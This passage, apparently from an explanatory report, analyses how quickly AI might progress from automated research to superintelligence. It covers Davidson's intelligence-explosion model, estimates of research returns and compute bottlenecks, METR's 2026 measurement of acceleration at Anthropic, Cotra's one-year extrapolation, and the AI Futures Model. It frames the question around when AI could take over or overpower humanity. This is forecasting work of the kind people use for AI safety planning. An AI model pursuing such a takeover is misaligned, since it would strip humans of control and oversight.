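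With a doubling ratio q, successive doublings take 4, 4q, 4q² months and so on. The first ten take a total of 4 × (1 − q¹⁰) ÷ (1 − q) months. At a ratio of 0.7, the second doubling takes 2.8 months, the tenth takes about five days, and all ten take about 13 months. At a ratio of 1.2, the tenth doubling alone takes 21 months, and all ten take about 8.7 years.

| Returns to research (r) | Doubling ratio | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes four months |
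|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 11 months |
| 2.1 | 0.7 | 13 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 8.7 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 18 years |

A faster first doubling shortens the time in every row proportionally. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take just over three months at a ratio of 0.7 and just over two years at 1.2, which is still an eightfold difference.

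The ratio also determines how much the lag depends on the number of doublings between automated research and superintelligence, which nobody knows. At a ratio of 0.7, five doublings take 11 months and twenty take just over 13, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about the number of doublings and still get the lag nearly right. At 1.2, five doublings take two and a half years and twenty take 62 years. A forecaster who is confident that the ratio is well below 1 can therefore be fairly confident that the lag is short, but one who thinks it is above 1 also has to know how much improvement a takeover requires.

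The ratio r falls towards zero as software approaches the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above human level. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs 10^24 operations between birth and working adulthood. Developers were already using close to 10^26 to train the largest models, so AI training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning. They add that if AI automates research sooner, r is less likely to have dropped below 1 by then, which is another reason to expect a shorter lag if AGI arrives early.

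### Estimates of r and of a year's progress

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. The best early evidence comes from image recognition, where Epoch AI counted the researchers publishing in the field and obtained a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The low end of that range matches the 8.7-year row of the table almost exactly, and the high end gives a lag slightly shorter than the 13-month row. For other kinds of software, the central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

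Eth and Davidson then adjust upwards, because most of these estimates cover only the efficiency of the core algorithms. They leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after training, such as better tools and prompts. Correcting for each omission might double r, so the best guess becomes roughly 1 to 4. Much of the case for an explosion depends on these adjustments, which are much less certain than the image-recognition figure, and that figure is itself uncertain.

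Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a probability distribution from their uncertainty about r, how much full automation initially speeds up research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance of an explosion that compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of one that compresses more than ten years.

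If r is 1 and software has supplied half of recent progress, software alone has to advance six times faster than before to deliver three years of progress in one. With an r above 1, a smaller initial speed-up is enough, because each doubling takes less time than the last. Ten years of progress would take about 33 doublings, so the second figure depends much more than the first on the limits to software. The estimates of those limits draw on interviews about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the brain. Davidson has called these estimates especially speculative and agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is much wider than in the simulation, which would raise the chance of a very dramatic explosion.

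Both figures measure progress in years at the recent pace, so neither is the probability that AI becomes capable of takeover within a year. A reader still has to estimate how many such years of progress separate automated AI research from AI that could overpower humanity.

### Whether research runs out of compute

The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments, which require chips. A company with a million automated researchers and the same chips as before may have far more ideas than it can test. The researchers could design more efficient experiments, but once they had eliminated the waste, progress would again depend on how many experiments they could run. And if ideas keep getting harder to find, each advance would take more experiments.

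How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, usually written σ, which measures how readily a company can replace one with the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and progress with fixed compute has a maximum speed however many researchers join. When σ is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, as each taxi needs one driver.

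Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ affects the condition for an explosion with fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour still helps, but r has to be high enough to make up for compute's contribution to research. If σ is below 1, an explosion needs each advance to make the next proportional advance easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers working at a constant rate could then have set off the explosion by themselves.

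They then estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they collected the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of chips and an estimate of research compute, which gave 27 observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the estimate of σ depends on how much more compute the companies used per employee as a result.

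Whitfill and Wu modeled the input to research in two ways. The first uses raw compute. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, because what works in a small model may fail in a big one. These experiments get more expensive as the largest models grow, even though compute gets cheaper every year.

| Data used by Whitfill and Wu | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
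|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two estimates in the first row lead to opposite conclusions. With raw compute, labour easily replaces compute and an explosion is plausible. With near-frontier experiments, σ is indistinguishable from zero (in the theory it cannot be negative), and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across their checks, but in the last row even the raw-compute estimate of σ falls below 1.

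The data are too weak to tell which estimate is better. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company and year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain its almost perfect fit. Companies were scaling up their models for many reasons besides cheap chips, but the raw-compute regression may attribute all of that growth to chip prices.

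### Davidson's reply

Davidson had answered the objection a few months earlier in a Forethought research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was responding to Epoch AI, which had pointed out that σ is about 0.7 in American manufacturing and that a value this low in AI research would soon stop an explosion. In a simple version of the model, with equal weight on labour and compute, that value caps software progress at about six times today's speed. Economists' estimates for other industries imply caps from about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

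Davidson thinks the lower caps are implausible. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, optimise every part of the system and come up with better ideas to test. He thinks all this would probably speed up progress at least tenfold. Most of these options don't exist in washing-machine factories. The industrial estimates also come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by many thousands. And they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a small survey, eight AI researchers guessed that raising all their colleagues to the level of the best would speed up progress sixfold.

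Davidson settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1. At the bottom of that range, progress can never exceed about 32 times today's speed. He says the choice of value within the range makes little difference early in an explosion, but the difference is noticeable in his formula. A thousandfold increase in research labour speeds up progress about tenfold if σ is 0.83, which is still very fast, and about 32-fold if σ is 1.

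His most important argument is that research depends on the number of experiments, and better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. So both inputs grow during an explosion, even though the amount of hardware stays the same.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute contributes about two-thirds of the research input at AI companies. On that estimate, if σ is 1 and compute is fixed, doubling the AI workforce speeds up research by only 26%. The image-recognition estimate of 1.4 for r means that each software doubling takes 1.64 times as much research as the one before. The doubling ratio is then 1.64 ÷ 1.26, or 1.3, and ten doublings take about 14 years. But if each software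 doubling also doubles the number of useful experiments, research speed doubles too. The ratio returns to 0.82, and ten doublings take 19 months.

Nobody would leave the number of chips unchanged for 14 years, so in the slower case progress would depend heavily on the growth of computing power. Software could still improve quickly, but the lag would depend on how fast manufacturers can build chips.

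Sceptics can reply that experiments on small models don't help if only large models give reliable answers. Better software improves frontier models too, but it doesn't increase the number of experiments a company can run at that scale. Davidson responds that small experiments can be informative, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. He also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

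The second response is good, but it assumes that the measured progress came from research rather than from larger training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that existing estimates of r can't separate these two causes, because software and compute grew together. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains over older designs in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Some of what looks like software progress might not have happened, or mattered, without more chips.

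Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from 2026, finds that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and that correcting them makes an explosion more likely. It also finds that these analyses ignored innovations that help only at large scale, and that including them makes an explosion less likely. Epoch AI says the net effect isn't clear. Other new theoretical work has not resolved the issue. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research but leaves experimental compute to later work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data and the compute for running and training models as further inputs that could run short.

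Training time could also slow an explosion, since each new generation of models may take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training runs, shrinking this delay as the explosion proceeds. The delay matters most at the beginning, when a company may have to wait for a run to finish before it has better models to do its research.

After weighing the compute objection, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defined this as effective compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware, which is equivalent to about five years of progress at the recent pace. So Davidson, the best-known advocate of the short lag, thinks an explosion this large probably won't happen. A smaller one, such as three years of progress in one year, could still be enough for a takeover.

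### How much weight the model can bear

A model like this shows which assumptions produce a short lag. Someone who expects AI to take decades to get from automated research to superintelligence must believe that r is well below 1, that compute is a severe bottleneck, that the distance between the two is enormous, or that people will choose to slow down. Each is a specific claim that others can dispute. Before 2023, people who disagreed about whether progress would "take off" had little more than intuitions to go on.

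The model is much less useful for estimating a date. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that nobody has systematically replicated Davidson's 2023 model or subjected it to adversarial testing. They also found that its output depends mainly on highly uncertain inputs, above all how fast AI takes over research tasks and how far that automation can go. Anyone can run the simulation online, but doing so doesn't test whether its equations are right. The results are also easy to misuse. The review itself at one point describes Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, although the simulated period ends at human level.

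The 2025 work has had more outside scrutiny, which has cast doubt on its central number. Ho and Whitfill estimated r again for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were all above 1. The uncertainty was large, but the whole 90% range for language models was above 1. They also estimated r for language models from OpenAI's spending and staff. Since late 2022, OpenAI's research inputs had grown by a factor of about 3.2 a year and training efficiency by a factor of about 3, which implies an r slightly below 1. With compute fixed and σ equal to 1, the effective returns fall to a third of the original values, which puts all their estimates below 1.

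These estimates have faults too. Papers on language models leave out ideas borrowed from image recognition, and OpenAI's payroll leaves out the academics whose work the company uses. If research effort outside the companies grew more slowly than effort inside them, the true r is higher. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

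The equations may fail in an explosion even if the estimates of r are accurate. Economists developed them for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. Applied to AI, they imply that an infinite number of researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to some number of extra copies, but nobody knows how many.

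Ho and Whitfill suggest that experiments would now be more useful than further modelling. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and measure how much the budget affects what they discover. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would provide direct evidence on the disagreement about near-frontier experiments. Only a few companies have enough chips for the largest tests, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that the results would settle the question.

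## METR's 2026 measurement at Anthropic and the one-year extrapolation

In 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The next day Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, published an argument that extrapolates from this estimate to superintelligence within a year.

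Cotra counts her year from the autumn of 2026, when people still direct AI research, to superintelligence. Her year therefore includes the time until AI research is fully automated as well as the lag after that.

### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

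The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the past year brought roughly two years of progress at the old rate. Other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

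METR based its overall judgement on more than this index. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training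 tasks on their own.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not settle the matter either.

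An earlier episode shows why outside access was useful. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with one indicator implying 1.97, and described a figure above two as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

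### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be making individual researchers much more than twice as productive, because their work is only one of several inputs.

She begins with effective compute. Because training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply the whole increase:

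required speed-up in algorithms = 2 + (old growth from compute ÷ old growth from algorithms)

Algorithms must now improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra gives this range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. With METR's guess of 80% for AI's share, the same calculation gives 2.2 to 2.6, which is within her wider range.

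The next step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. She treats labour and experiments as about equally important, which makes both powers one half:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

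Under this formula, with experiment compute fixed, doubling labour makes progress only 41% faster. The multiple of labour required is the square of the speedup, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The range of 4 to 9 depends on the Cobb-Douglas formula, which assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, equals 1. Lowering σ to 0.83, the bottom of Davidson's range, changes the result to about 4.5 to 12. Keeping σ at 1 but giving compute two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, means cubing instead of squaring, which gives 8 to 27. In the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, σ is zero and extra labour alone could not have sped up progress. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against that version, provided METR is right about AI's role and AI has not simply reduced the compute that experiments need.

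Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Before AI helped much, hiring and growing compute made up for this and kept progress steady. Progress at twice the old rate needs research labour to grow faster too, but Anthropic can't speed up hiring much, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the labour speed-up needed after several months of faster progress may be about 10x, though it could be substantially more or less.

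Cotra compares ten times the labour to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This isn't the same as having ten times the staff, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition. A fourfold speed-up means that Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI assistance or with no AI and technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour. The post, written in April, called even a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time.

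In Cotra's argument, the labour speed-up is large because labour has a limited effect, so its size is not a reason to expect explosive progress. Someone who raises the estimate from 10 to 25 by giving compute more weight should also expect each further gain in labour to produce less progress.

### How compounding gives a year

Cotra then claims that the acceleration could cause further acceleration, as in Davidson's model. She calls the result, superintelligence within a year, a naive extrapolation.

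A simple calculation with invented assumptions shows how the sum can come to about a year. It assumes that the pace doubles after every year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate. Once the pace is twice the old rate, the next year's worth takes six months, and the ones after that take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on. These times add up to 12 months at most, however much progress superintelligence requires.

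| How the pace changes, starting from twice the old rate | Time for five years' worth of progress | Time for ten years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles after every year's worth | 11.6 months | 12 months |
| Doubles after every two years' worth | 19.5 months | 23 months |
| Stays at twice the old rate | 2.5 years | 5 years |

METR's range for the current pace affects the limit moderately. In the top row, starting at 1.3 times the old rate lengthens the limit from 12 months to about 18, and starting at 3 times shortens it to 8. How the pace changes from here matters more, but the published measurement provides little evidence about that. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in the year after October 2025, as its pace rose from the old rate to about twice that, which fits the middle row. But METR's figure of 1.9 is an average for the whole period, so the data also fit a single increase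 in late 2025 followed by a steady pace, as in the bottom row.

Davidson's model gives a similar figure if a software intelligence explosion occurs. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that AI efficiency was doubling about every six months. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, a doubling takes 2.4 months. If each doubling then takes 0.82 times as long as the one before, as the image-recognition estimate of r implies, the first ten take about eleven and a half months, and all the rest together add less than two. If each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the first ten take more than five years.

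This calculation is generous, because the ratio formula applies only once AI has replaced human researchers, which hasn't happened yet. Until then, slow human steps can hold up the loop. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

### OpenAI's research agents and pretraining loss

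A second company published relevant data later the same month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, measures how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Research tasks given to OpenAI's agents | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
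| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents completed the longer tasks more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March. So in seven months, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had at least roughly doubled. Their success rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

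These figures support the first step in Cotra's argument, that AI now does a substantial amount of research work, but they don't measure how much faster research goes, since the tasks left to people still slow it down. Researchers may also hand over different tasks as they learn what agents are good at. In September, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Its staff still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is later than the date Cotra's extrapolation gives for superintelligence.

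OpenAI's other release looks more dramatic. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that the industry should track it.

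METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, the decline would normally slow, because each further drop in loss takes more computing power than the one before.

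The sevenfold figure can't replace METR's twofold one in Cotra's calculation, because loss is on a different scale and nobody knows how much a given drop in loss adds to a model's ability to do research. Kaplan (2026), who publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in the almost three years between them.

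That long flat stretch suggests another explanation for the sudden drop. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, much of the drop came from research already done and computing power OpenAI had not yet used, and the rate should fall once that backlog is gone. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, without claiming that it is definitely true. It seems at least as plausible as a sevenfold acceleration by AI.

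Measurement problems could also contribute. The sample of text was small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons. Two broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend. METR has since suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, which would explain the discrepancy. However, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed it less than its usual reports.

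### How well the extrapolation holds up

The twofold figure comes from Anthropic alone. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, exaggerating its later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would weaken Cotra's starting point. A pace of 1.4 in the top row of the compounding table would still give a limit of about 17 months.

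The window is also only a year long, and a few models have a large effect on the trend. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no change in the rate before or after, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. In another LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one also fits well. The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters because moving to a larger kind of model is a one-off gain, and only the steeper slope can compound. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. That would mean the pace was still rising, as Cotra's argument requires, but the error bars are too wide to tell.

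The index may overstate useful progress as well. It covers tasks whose answers a program can check, and METR warned that the results might not carry over to broader, less defined work. Training may also have fitted the models too closely to the benchmarks. Full automation would require work such as choosing a research direction, which is hard to score. The full title of another METR report from that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

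Cotra finds support for her tenfold estimate in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their speed-up at about 12 times. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. EconoTimes reports that 12 was at the high end of the results from quick Slack polls, and that METR gave the polls little weight because staff had not thought much about their answers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. People tend to notice the tasks AI finishes in minutes more than the hours they spend checking its work. Cotra's estimate is also so rough that a poll result of 5 or 20 would have seemed to support it.

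Revenue offers a check that doesn't rely on benchmarks or staff opinion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. He asked whether the company could then keep to its longer-term trend of about tenfold a year or would slow towards OpenAI's rate. Growth was bound to slow from 81-fold, but a fall to well below tenfold while capabilities improved twice as fast as before would need explaining. The index might exaggerate what the models can do for customers, the company might have run short of chips to serve them, or customers might be slow to adopt new tools. Unreleased models also count towards METR's estimate but earn nothing. Slowing revenue would therefore give more reason to doubt that the world is changing twice as fast than to doubt that Anthropic's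 research is.

Forecasters still took METR's report seriously. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines, and Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites the report as one reason he expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten but thought some people were shortening theirs too much. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He is cautious mainly because small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to very different dates, and past observations are too noisy to measure the acceleration precisely. He also thought much of the news was old, because Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the same year, six weeks earlier, and anyone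 who had believed it had little reason to change their mind much.

His position seems reasonable. METR's report makes it hard to argue that AI has no real effect on AI research, and it makes very fast progress in 2027 seem more likely. It is much weaker evidence for the specific figure of one year.

### A measured speed-up and an unmeasured lag

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but not how far they were from superintelligence. The time needed to reach superintelligence depends heavily on that distance if progress continues at a steady twofold pace, but hardly at all if progress accelerates as sharply as in the top row of the compounding table.

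METR's data are even weaker evidence about the lag after automated research. METR studied a company where people run the research with AI's help, but the lag starts once AI runs it alone. Progress might then speed up because the slow human steps are gone, or be held back by a shortage of experiments that human-led research has not yet faced. A twofold speed-up today is compatible with a lag of either six months or ten years.

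Adding Cotra's year to a forecast of automated research would also count some progress twice. A reader who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2027 and added a year would get superintelligence at the end of 2028, but Cotra's extrapolation starts from the present and ends in late 2027. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's figures on automation and finds that AI would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The two extrapolations together leave almost no time between automated research and superintelligence. Anyone who thinks the gap must be at least several months has to reject Cotra's date or expect full automation sooner than Todd's trend suggests.

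## The AI Futures Model

Arrival forecasts and takeoff models usually come from different people who use different definitions, so it is easy to mismatch milestones or count progress twice when combining them. The AI Futures Model avoids these problems by simulating arrival and lag in the same run. The AI Futures Project released it in December 2025 to replace the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. Each run follows a leading AI company's computing power, staff and software from the present until AI nears the limits of intelligence. The modellers run it many times with inputs drawn randomly from ranges they find plausible, and record when each run reaches each milestone.

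| Milestone | Test used in the model |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | With 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders, it gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | With 1% of the computing power, it is as good at directing research as a staff made up entirely of the company's best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | It exceeds the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median one |
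| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Under the same conditions, it exceeds the best human in those jobs by twice as much as the best exceeds the median professional |

### Three stages

The first stage runs from the present to the AC. In the original version, this stage extrapolates METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The modellers guess what time horizon an AC would need, and the model calculates when AI will reach it. Time horizon grows more slowly if growth in chips or staff slows, and faster if AI speeds up research. The modellers also think that later doublings probably come faster than earlier ones, because an AI that outperforms people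 on coding tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

The second stage runs from the AC to the SAR. At the start, AI writes the code, but people still choose the experiments. How long the stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI is at choosing experiments when the AC arrives, and how quickly that skill improves.

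In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. According to the AI Futures Project, the simulated time from SAR to ASI ranges from a few months to much longer if self-improvement stalls and further progress requires more chips.

### Research taste

Research taste is the skill that separates a SAR from an AC. It means setting good research directions, picking the experiments most worth running and learning from the results. The model measures it by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. In the December version, the best researchers got about 3.7 times as much value per experiment as the median researcher.

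Taste, the ability to choose good experiments, drives takeoff in the model because computing power for experiments is scarce. Once AI writes all the code, coding faster helps little because experiments still have to wait for chips, while better taste gets more out of the same chips. The model therefore incorporates much of the compute objection to Davidson's argument, and whether it produces an explosion depends mainly on whether AI can choose experiments much better than people do.

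Better algorithms improve AI's taste, but finding them uses up the easiest ideas. With the median inputs and a fixed number of chips, each doubling of software efficiency raises the value of an experiment by about 19%, but research must be about 24% more productive for the next doubling to take the same time. Each software doubling therefore takes about 5% longer than the one before. Taste takes about four software doublings to double, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before, which is a doubling ratio of 1.2.

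A small change in the inputs reverses this result. If each software doubling raised the value of an experiment by 25% instead of 19%, each doubling would take less time than the last, and progress would accelerate without new chips. Nobody had measured AI's research taste well enough to distinguish 19% from 25%. The modellers based their estimate of how fast it improves on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures of skill, which may be a poor guide to research.

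By August 2026, P-Zero Research had early results from a test of research taste. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his ratio between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo already used a speed of 3 and a ratio of about 4. With the rest of the December formula unchanged, Lifland's new values lower the doubling ratio to about 1.07 and Kokotajlo's lower it to about 0.9. Lifland and Kokotajlo built the model together, but their values imply different answers about whether taste alone would produce an explosion.

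### Lifland's forecast in December 2025

Eli Lifland published both the model's results with his inputs and his own forecast, which adjusts those results for things the model leaves out.

| Lifland's figures, December 2025 | Model | After his adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for the AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Date with a 90% chance of an AC | 2062 | 2085 |
| ASI within one year of the AC | 26% | 30% |
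| ASI within three years of the AC | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's adjustments make arrival later and the lag shorter. He made his AC date later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because training data could run short. The group's previous model had given a date that he thought was too early, and he was glad he hadn't followed it. He shortened the lag mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He expected these effects to matter most in runs without a software explosion, which is why the three-year figure rises much more than the one-year figure. His 60% therefore depends a good deal on his judgement about effects the model doesn't simulate.

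His figures can be combined roughly into a date for ASI. He gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032. A smooth curve through his percentiles gives about 56% by mid-2034 and 59% by mid-2035. The lag has a 30% chance of being under one year, a 30% chance of being between one and three, and a 40% chance of being longer. If the lag doesn't depend on the arrival date, the chance of ASI by mid-2035 lies between two limits:

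- If every lag is as long as its band allows, the chance is 0.30 × 0.56 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.32. The lags of more than three years count as too long.
- If every lag is as short as its band allows, the chance is 0.30 × 0.59 + 0.30 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.55.

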